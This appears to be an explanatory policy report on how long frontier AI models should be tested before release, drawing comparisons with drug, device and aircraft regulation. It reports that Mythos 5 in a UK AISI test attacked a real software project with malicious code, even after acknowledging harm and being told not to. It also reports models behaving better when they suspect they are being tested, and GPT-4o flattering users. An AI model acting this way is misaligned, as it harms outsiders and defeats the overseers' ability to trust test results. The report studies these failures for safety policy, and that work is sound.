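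Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 to some American organisations about a month before the test, so the model was already in limited release. UK AISI stresses that the public could not buy the models in the form it tested, which had internet access and no hacking safeguards. But iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Anthropic supplies Mythos 5 to its partners without the safety filters used on Fable 5. The partners' model may therefore have been fairly close to the one that misbehaved.

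The attacks on Fable 5's safeguards before its launch tested what people could get the model to do, but in July nobody had asked Mythos 5 to deceive anyone. Its task was hard, and an error in the instructions sometimes made it look impossible to complete without breaking the rules. The model also had open internet access, and no one had told it to leave outsiders alone.

More attempts under those conditions might have exposed the problem before launch. Mythos 5 attacked the software project in one of its 43 attempts. At that rate, testers would need about 100 attempts for a 90% chance of seeing an attack. A test that started from a situation like the one just before the attack would have needed far fewer attempts. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that when Anthropic replayed the attempt from shortly before the attack, Mythos 5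 attacked in 83% of the replays. Three other models did so in 0% to 13%.

Testing for longer in the same way would also have been dangerous. The economic models described earlier assume that tests before release do not expose the public, but this test put outsiders at risk. One attempt also left behind accounts and instructions that later attempts found and used. Anthropic had a similar failure with tests built by an outside firm. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that a configuration mistake connected its models to the internet, and they broke into real computer systems. Among the October suits against OpenAI, Iowa's has a separate count about the company's testing of autonomous agents, so testing can also create liability.

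### Asking a model and watching what it does

UK AISI's follow-up shows why the choice of test matters. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) went back to the point just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. On long tasks, the model works from a summary of what it has done so far. They added to that summary up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise and that the internet connection was live. They then let the model continue, with another program simulating the outside world so that nothing reached the real internet. Separately, they asked Mythos 5 whether an attack would harm a real person.

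After about four additions to the summary, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would cause harm and was outside the exercise. It still attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the summary also included an explicit instruction not to attack, the model still attacked in three of 25 samples. A questionnaire would therefore have made the model look safe. Five other models in the same experiment, including the older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, often attacked after acknowledging the harm. For some of them, the gap between their answers and their actions depended on how the researchers worded the question.

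UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including within the limits people set for it. In a separate report on its tests of earlier Claude models, UK AISI calls alignment tests "nascent" and harder than tests of ability. A model that breaks into a network has shown that it can do so, but good behavior in a test doesn't show that a model will behave well elsewhere.

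### Models that recognise tests

Some models now write in their reasoning that they are probably in a test. This can distort the test results, and a model that mistakes reality for a test may do real damage. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on poor evidence, that a project's maintainer was part of the simulation. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although plenty of human programmers keep such a file.

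Other models behave better when they suspect a test. Claude Opus 5.5, a later Anthropic model, attacked much less than its predecessors, but it also wrote more often that someone might be testing its alignment. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may explain part of the improvement. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the main comparison because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust its results. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), UK AISI and Anthropic disagree over whether newer models did better because of better training or because they recognised the tests.

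The case for longer testing is much weaker if a model can recognise when it is being tested. If one round of tests catches a dangerous model 60% of the time, three independent rounds would catch it about 94% of the time. But if the model recognises nine rounds in ten as tests and behaves well in those, each round catches it 6% of the time and three rounds catch it 17% of the time. It would take about 45 rounds to reach 94%. If the model recognises every round, no amount of this kind of testing will catch it.

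Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to take misbehaviour seriously even when a model has written that its surroundings are simulated, because some models write the same thing in real use. Bad test results are therefore still informative, but good results, which a developer needs to justify a release, have become less so.

### Whether extra time yields more information

METR examined a company's evidence in more depth than most pre-release tests allow. On October 20, 2026, it published a review of part of Anthropic's risk report, in which Anthropic had concluded that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as of July. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment"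 and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

If the models are safe mainly because of what they can't do, each more capable release weakens the case for their safety. Another month of the same assessment would not fix methods that might miss the danger. Access to unpublished evidence did help. Anthropic showed METR examples left out of the public report, and from these METR concluded that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A longer review of the public report alone might not have revealed this.

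The best evidence for more review time comes from an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had introduced a 24-hour alignment review before its own staff could use the model widely for long, independent tasks. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, during monitored use inside the company. Anthropic acknowledged that long tasks were hard to test in a short period. A task that takes the model days can't be completed in a 24-hour review. Several weeks of closely monitored internal use would probably have revealed more than the review did, although the institute uses the case to argue for gradual release and continuous monitoring.

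Outside testers can also have more time to investigate a failure than to review a model before its release. After the incidents in Anthropic's own tests, the company gave METR eight weeks to investigate, with the option of an extension. That is at least twice as long as METR had before release with any of the models listed earlier.

No study has yet related the length of testing to later harm across AI models, and such a study would be hard to do well. The drug studies compared hundreds of products using a common definition of review time, while the public record of AI testing covers a few models and measures different things. Nobody publishes the number of serious harms per user for each model. Selection would also distort the comparison if developers spent longer testing the models that worried them. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*,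 find no stable scientific consensus even on more basic questions in the field.

An experiment would be more useful than waiting until there are enough models to compare. A developer could give several outside teams the same unreleased model, randomly assign each team two or six weeks to test it, and count the serious problems each one found. Giving some teams deeper access would show whether that helped them find more problems than the extra four weeks did.

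### What the corrections cost

Developers have published how long some corrections took but almost nothing about what they cost.

| Problem | Correction | Known scale |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | Return to the previous version | About 24 hours |
| Way around Fable 5's safeguards | Withdrawal and a new filter | 19 days offline |
| UK AISI's July test | Search of old tests for similar behaviour | About 40,000 transcripts |
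| Anthropic's test incidents | Search of old transcripts | 9.2 million reviewed by Claude |
| Deaths linked to ChatGPT | Lawsuits | No known payment in Raine |

The first correction was quick because OpenAI runs GPT-4o on its own servers and still had the older version. A developer that keeps control of its model can avoid most of the cost of a grounding like that of the 737 MAX. OpenAI also had to work out what had gone wrong and improve its training and tests, but it has not said how much that work cost.

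Compensation could cost far more than the technical repair. Jury awards over the Ethiopian 737 MAX crash ranged from about $28 million to $49.5 million. At those rates, OpenAI would pay roughly $140 million to $250 million for the five deaths in the San Francisco motion. This estimate only indicates scale, because Boeing had accepted liability for the crash, while OpenAI denies liability for the deaths. Fines are likely to matter less. New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company its law covers.

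### What a rollback cannot undo

A rollback stops a model from doing further harm if the earlier version is safer. OpenAI returned users to an earlier version of GPT-4o, which the families also call dangerous in their suits. The rollback removed the flattery that the April update had added but left any earlier faults in place. Similarly, a partner that replaced Mythos 5 with Claude Opus 4.8 would have had a model that also attacked in UK AISI's replays.

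A rollback also cannot reverse what people did while the faulty version was running. Someone who stopped taking a medicine or left a job on the advice of the flattering version of GPT-4o still had to live with the result, and no correction can undo a death. Detecting such harms early protects only the people who have not yet been hurt.

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can run a copy. These developers can release a corrected version, but they cannot take back copies that people have already downloaded. Marketing AI Institute quotes its founder, Paul Roetzer, as saying that OpenAI could not have rolled back the GPT-4o update if the model had been open.

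The total harm from a flaw can depend heavily on whether the developer can correct every copy of the model. Suppose a flaw causes one unit of harm a day and the developer corrects it after five days. If the developer controls every copy, the total harm is 5 units. If people have downloaded the weights and half of all use continues on faulty copies for another 360 days, the total is 185 units, or 37 times as much. Ottaviani and Wickelgren's reasoning about releases that are expensive to reverse implies that a developer should demand stronger evidence before publishing weights than before offering the same model on its own servers. The developer could also offer the model on its own servers first and publish the weights only after several months of monitored use.

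## How far evidence from other sectors applies to frontier AI

In 2026 Kevin Hassett, who directs the White House's National Economic Council, said the Trump administration might require advanced AI models to be "proven safe" before release, "just like an FDA drug". The White House chief of staff soon played the remark down, according to *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* (2026), an essay that opposes the idea. The case for such a requirement depends partly on how closely an AI model resembles a drug.

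### Where drug-style approval fits badly

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines that resemblance. Daniel Carpenter also led the research on drugs approved just before FDA deadlines. Drug companies have a strong reason to cooperate with the FDA because much of their future profit depends on drugs it has not yet approved.

Approval also works for drugs because the FDA can identify the product and its maker, knows when trials take place, and knows most of the dangers to look for. Liver damage, for example, is a familiar side effect with established measurements, and trials are usually large enough to estimate how often it occurs. Carpenter and Ezell find that several of these conditions do not hold for frontier AI.

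A drug is a particular molecule, but a developer or customer can give an AI model abilities that reviewers never tested by retraining it on new data or connecting it to software that lets it use tools. The FDA can also combine reports from thousands of patients who took the same drug, whereas reports about differently modified copies of a model are harder to combine. This problem is most serious when a developer publishes a model's weights. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, a regulator could require permission for changes that affect safety, as the FDA does for approved medical devices. The regulator would still have to recognise which changes matter, which the FAA failed to do with the 737 MAX.

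**Deep uncertainty.** Regulators cannot attach reliable probabilities to many of the harms AI might cause, and may not have thought of some of them. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming with the stress tests that financial regulators ran before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a steep enough fall in house prices. Testers likewise tend to look for failures they can already imagine. This is a strong objection to relying on a pre-release test, but it also weakens the case for correcting problems later, because regulators cannot be sure they could reverse a harm they did not foresee.

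A model can harm people who never used it, including people in other countries, and developers could move to places with weaker rules. An unreleased model can also be dangerous because someone could steal and use it, whereas an abandoned drug can be stored without harming anyone. Approval might therefore have to cover training as well as sale, and countries would need to coordinate their rules more closely than they do for drugs.

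The company that trains a model is often not the one that builds a product with it, and the product developer may lack the access or expertise to test the model properly. Doctors and insurers help enforce drug rules by refusing to prescribe or pay for unapproved products, but AI has no equivalent. High training costs currently limit the number of frontier developers, which makes them easier to supervise, though cheaper methods could change that. Regulators could detect large training runs through the companies that supply the computing power.

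Carpenter and Ezell think the two greatest obstacles are enforcement and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk. Enforcement is difficult even for the FDA. They cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do follow-up studies.

### What regulators could still learn

These obstacles may not be permanent. The 1906 US drug law let the government inspect and remove products only after they went on sale. US law began requiring review before sale in the 1930s and proof that a drug works in 1962. Methods for testing drugs improved over the same period. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that registration and reporting rules for AI could similarly help regulators learn how to define a model, which tests are informative and how to detect companies that break the rules.

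The state laws in California, New York and Illinois could provide some of that experience. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) points out that clinical trials and aviation also depend on mandatory disclosure, independent audits and incident reporting. Governments can introduce all three without requiring approval.

Competition between countries need not weaken the rules. Carpenter and Ezell note that European drug regulation used to be looser than American regulation and moved towards it. But learning by experience has a serious drawback. As they acknowledge, a catastrophe could create conditions that are hard to escape.

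### How the sectors compare

The table gives typical cases, and products within each sector vary widely.

| | Drugs | Medical devices | Aircraft | Patents | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability after release | Same molecule | Mostly stable, with new versions | Stable design, with modified models later | Mostly fixed | Frequent updates, and users can modify some models |
| How well tests predict harm | Well for common, early harms | Varies, and many devices have no clinical trial | Well for failures engineers anticipate | Examiners miss many invalid patents | Poorly for new uses and for models that recognise tests |
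| How fast people notice harm | Months to years | Often years for implants | A crash at once, its cause later | Often years, in a dispute | Days for obvious faults, perhaps never for subtle ones |
| Whether correction is possible | Withdrawal stops new use | Implants may need surgery | Grounding stops flights | A court can cancel the patent | Rollback works only on copies the developer controls |
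| Who bears the harm | Mostly patients | Mostly patients | Passengers and crew | Competitors and their customers | Users and outsiders |
| Time on sale | Often decades | Years to decades | Decades | Up to about 20 years of protection | Often about a year |

Evidence about how reviewers behave probably applies to AI better than evidence about particular products. The patent studies found that examiners with fewer hours missed more problems, and December drug approvals suggest that rushing makes reviews worse. Neither effect obviously depends on what is being reviewed. The MAX is also relevant because outside testers of AI models, like the plane's regulators, rely on the developer for information. But the estimate that a ten-month cut in drug review raises serious reactions by 12% can't be used to predict the size of any effect in AI.

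Aviation also has a numerical limit on acceptable risk, which AI rules lack. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, explain that a safety-critical aircraft function such as flight control may fail at most once in a billion hours. They propose that a regulator set a maximum failure rate for each AI system and the range of inputs to which that rate applies. Testers would then estimate the actual rate from samples.

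If failures are independent and none occur in testing, it takes about 3 million tests to be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below one in a million, and about 3 billion to be as confident that it is below one in a billion. The result would also apply only to inputs like those tested. Levy and Perl cite research in which small changes to the format of a request made leading models switch between refusing and complying 5% to 20% of the time. Their method also does not cover deliberate attacks, a large part of the concern about frontier models.

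Even in aviation, a numerical limit has not been enough. Levy and Perl write that no commercial aircraft has crashed because of a failure in software certified under the main aviation standard. That can be true despite the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes because MCAS, the flight-control software involved, worked as designed. The design was dangerous, and more tests of whether the software followed the design would not have revealed the danger.

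### The case for approval

The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) takes no position on creating a new agency but argues that requiring approval makes companies produce evidence. Drug companies had little reason to study how their products worked until they needed the results to enter the market. The model by Figueroa and colleagues supports this argument, because companies in it look for harm only if rules give them a reason to. AI developers already publish many test results voluntarily, but they decide when the evidence is sufficient. A regulator with a veto could, for example, have delayed the release of Claude Opus 4.6 until Apollo Research had time for a formal assessment.

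The AI Now Institute also argues that regulators have the most power before a product goes on sale, and that large technology companies can treat later fines as a business expense. The FDA's slow withdrawal of the pregnancy drug Makena fits this argument. The June 2026 withdrawal of Anthropic's models, three days after their release, is a counterexample, though it is better evidence of the government's power than of a reliable system for correcting mistakes.

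Approval could also require evidence of a product's benefits, which AI safety tests mostly do not measure. A regulator needs that evidence to judge what people would lose if approval were delayed. But nobody could test every use of a general-purpose model. The AI Now Institute thinks FDA-style review fits specific applications better than the underlying models, and suggests looking to financial regulation for the models. Reviewing applications would suit an AI system for reading scans, but it would not prevent someone from using the underlying model for hacking.

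### The case against approval

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that delaying a product can kill more people than the product itself would. Its main example is propranolol, a heart drug that the FDA approved in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe. The essay cites estimates that delays to propranolol and related drugs caused thousands of deaths a year. It also argues that delaying a frontier model could do even more damage, because the model might speed up work across the economy.

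Most users waiting for a new model can use the previous one, so the loss from a month's delay is the extra benefit the new model would have provided in that month. That loss could be large if the new model were the first to do something important, such as finding a dangerous class of software vulnerability, and small if it only did familiar tasks slightly better.

The essay also contrasts models that last 10 to 15 months with drugs that take 10 to 15 years to develop. The comparison overstates the problem, because the drug figure includes discovery and trials as well as the FDA's review. An AI review would not have to last as long as either.

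Another objection is that approval favours large companies, which can afford lawyers and delays. Rogers's study of medical devices supports this, since lighter review raised submissions most among inexperienced companies. A law could exempt small AI companies, but a small company might build a model as dangerous as a large one's. Basing the exemption on a model's abilities would avoid that problem, but would require measuring those abilities first.

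The essay also argues that requiring approval could violate the US Constitution's protection of speech, because it would require permission to release a tool that produces speech. The AI Now Institute lists this as an unresolved question and suggests that controlling a product's sale may be legally safer than controlling its marketing, the trigger for FDA regulation of drugs.

Londoño worries that companies would capture the regulator or that politicians would use it to punish companies they dislike. The FDA's voucher programme, which Congress did not create, gives some grounds for the worry about politicians. Londoño would still prefer an FDA-like process set up by Congress to the White House's current approach. An agency bound by law would have to give public reasons for its decisions, and companies could appeal them. In June 2026, by Londoño's account, the government relied on verbal evidence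 and Anthropic had to negotiate in private.

### How much of a model's commercial life a review takes

A review of fixed length costs more when the product is on sale for less time, and Anthropic's Opus models show how short that time can be. Releasebot's *Anthropic API Release Notes* dates the launch of Opus 4.5 to November 24, 2025. The launch dates of the later models follow from Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, in which the company promises to keep each of them for at least a year from launch. MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Opus 4.8 With Gains in Coding and Honesty* (2026) confirms one of these dates.

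| Model | Release | Days until the next Opus model | 30 days as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | November 24, 2025 | 73 | 41% |
| Opus 4.6 | February 5, 2026 | 70 | 43% |
| Opus 4.7 | April 16, 2026 | 42 | 71% |
| Opus 4.8 | May 28, 2026 | 57 | 53% |
| Opus 5 | July 24, 2026 | 60 | 50% |

The next model, Opus 5.5, came out on September 22, 2026. An Opus model was the newest for 60 days on average, so a 30-day review would take half that time.

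Models stay on sale much longer than that. Anthropic plans to retire Opus 4.5 on January 22, 2027, 424 days after launch, and 30 days is 7% of that time. Some resellers drop models sooner. GitHub (2026) scheduled the removal of Opus 4.5 from its Copilot programming assistant for September 1, 2026, 281 days after launch, and 30 days is 11% of that time.

Suppose a drug company files a 20-year patent two years before human trials, and the trials take 7.2 years, the median for drugs outside the FDA's faster programmes. That leaves 10.8 years of protection, of which a ten-month review takes about 8%. By this measure, a 30-day review of Opus 4.5 is proportionally about as long as a ten-month drug review. Drugs can also sell for decades after their patents expire. Propranolol has been on the US market for about 58 years, and ten months is 1.4% of that.

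Applying the drug timetable to AI would be much more disruptive. A ten-month wait starting on Opus 4.5's actual release date would have delayed it until two days after Opus 5.5 reached users, and taken up 72% of its planned time on sale.

Even the 7% figure may overstate the lasting loss from a 30-day review. If every Opus model waited 30 days, each would still have its usual time as the newest, because its successor would wait too. Users would get each model a month late, but the delays would not add up as long as Anthropic could keep developing the next model during each review. A drug company cannot recover the time so easily, because its patent expires on a fixed date. An AI developer would lose more if its competitors avoided the review or if reviewers fell behind.

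### Whether to adopt AI gradually

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) gives an economic argument for slow adoption. In its model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to one that improves faster but might cause a disaster. Some sectors that switch will be unable to go back. The longer society goes without a disaster, the more confident it becomes that none is coming, so more sectors should switch over time.

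A sector should switch when its immediate gain exceeds μ × λ × η × L, where μ is the current estimated probability that a disaster will eventually happen, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, η is the chance that the sector could not switch back, and L is the sector's long-term loss if it were stuck. In the paper's example, μ starts at 20%, λ is 5% and η is 50%, so the threshold starts at 0.5% of L a year. After 20 years without a disaster, μ would fall to about 8%.

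With these values, full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster. Faster growth can justify more caution because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. In the slower-growth case, the formula implies that even the least dangerous sector should wait about 18 years, partly because it assumes the new technology starts out no better than the old one.

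The model does not make a case for a 30-day review. In the example, waiting a month lowers the estimated chance of disaster only from 20% to 19.93%. No targeted testing takes place during that month, and such testing could reveal much more. The model better supports restricting the most dangerous uses. Acemoglu and Lensman show that companies adopt the technology too quickly when they bear only part of the damage, and that keeping it out of high-risk sectors for a time can improve the outcome.

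Their result depends on learning about harm without using the technology. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) examines the case where people can discover harm only through use. To illustrate the difference with an invented example based on that model, suppose a product has a 35% chance of being harmful. In each of two periods, releasing it to everyone brings a gain of 10 if it is safe and a loss of 20 if it is harmful. The more people use it in the first period, the more likely they are to discover any harm. Release to everyone always reveals it, while release to half has a 50% chance of revealing it.

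| How people discover harm | Is release reversible? | Best first step | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Yes | Release to everyone | 6 |
| Use | No | Release to about half | 1 |
| A test that catches half of harmful products | Yes or no | Test without releasing | 3 |

Releasing the product to everyone has an expected loss of 0.5 in the first period. If the company can reverse the release, it continues only with a safe product, for an expected gain of 6.5 in the second period. If the release is irreversible, the expected loss of 0.5 repeats, and releasing to only half the public limits the damage while still providing some evidence. But if testing can find the harm without any release, there is no reason to expose the public to a product that is harmful on average.

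The main question is therefore whether tests or users reveal the harm, and AI has examples of both. A test for flattery would probably have caught the fault in GPT-4o, while the effects of months of conversation may appear only in use. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) finds that liability and other controls after release work better than restrictions before release in many scenarios. Liability works less well if the harm could exceed what the company can pay.

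### Releasing to a limited group first

Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* argues for small-scale experiments instead of a pause, so that people can identify harms early enough to limit the damage. Staged release applies this idea by giving a limited group access to a model first. Developers sometimes do this already, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* record that when Claude Fable 5.2 became generally available in November 2026, only verified organisations could use Mythos 5.2, which has the same capabilities.

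Releasing a popular chatbot to even a small share of its users can reveal uncommon harms. If a service has 500 million users, a 1% release reaches 5 million, and a harm that affects one user in 100,000 would cause about 50 cases instead of 5,000. In Gans's model, the chance of discovering a harm is proportional to the number of users, so a 1% release would reveal it only 1% of the time. Real services may need far fewer users to discover a harm than that model implies, provided someone can recognise the cases.

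Staged release still delays the benefits for most people. Suppose a developer gives a model to 1% of users for two weeks, then to 10% for two weeks, and then to everyone. Nine in ten users would wait four weeks, almost as long as under a 30-day review. But by then the developer would have evidence from real use. It could also choose early users who would benefit most, such as people who defend computer systems.

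Trusted organisations given early access may discover that a model makes mistakes or exceeds its instructions, but they are unlikely to use it as a criminal would. A few weeks of early access would also be too short to reveal harms that develop over months. A single user could cause a catastrophe with a sufficiently dangerous model, so the developer would need to rule out that risk before even the smallest public release.

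The developer also has to measure the right thing at each stage, which OpenAI did not do in its small trial of the flattering GPT-4o. A regulator could require developers to specify in advance which harms they will look for and which results would stop them from expanding the release. Drug trials work somewhat like this, moving from small groups to larger ones as evidence accumulates, but there the FDA can stop a trial.
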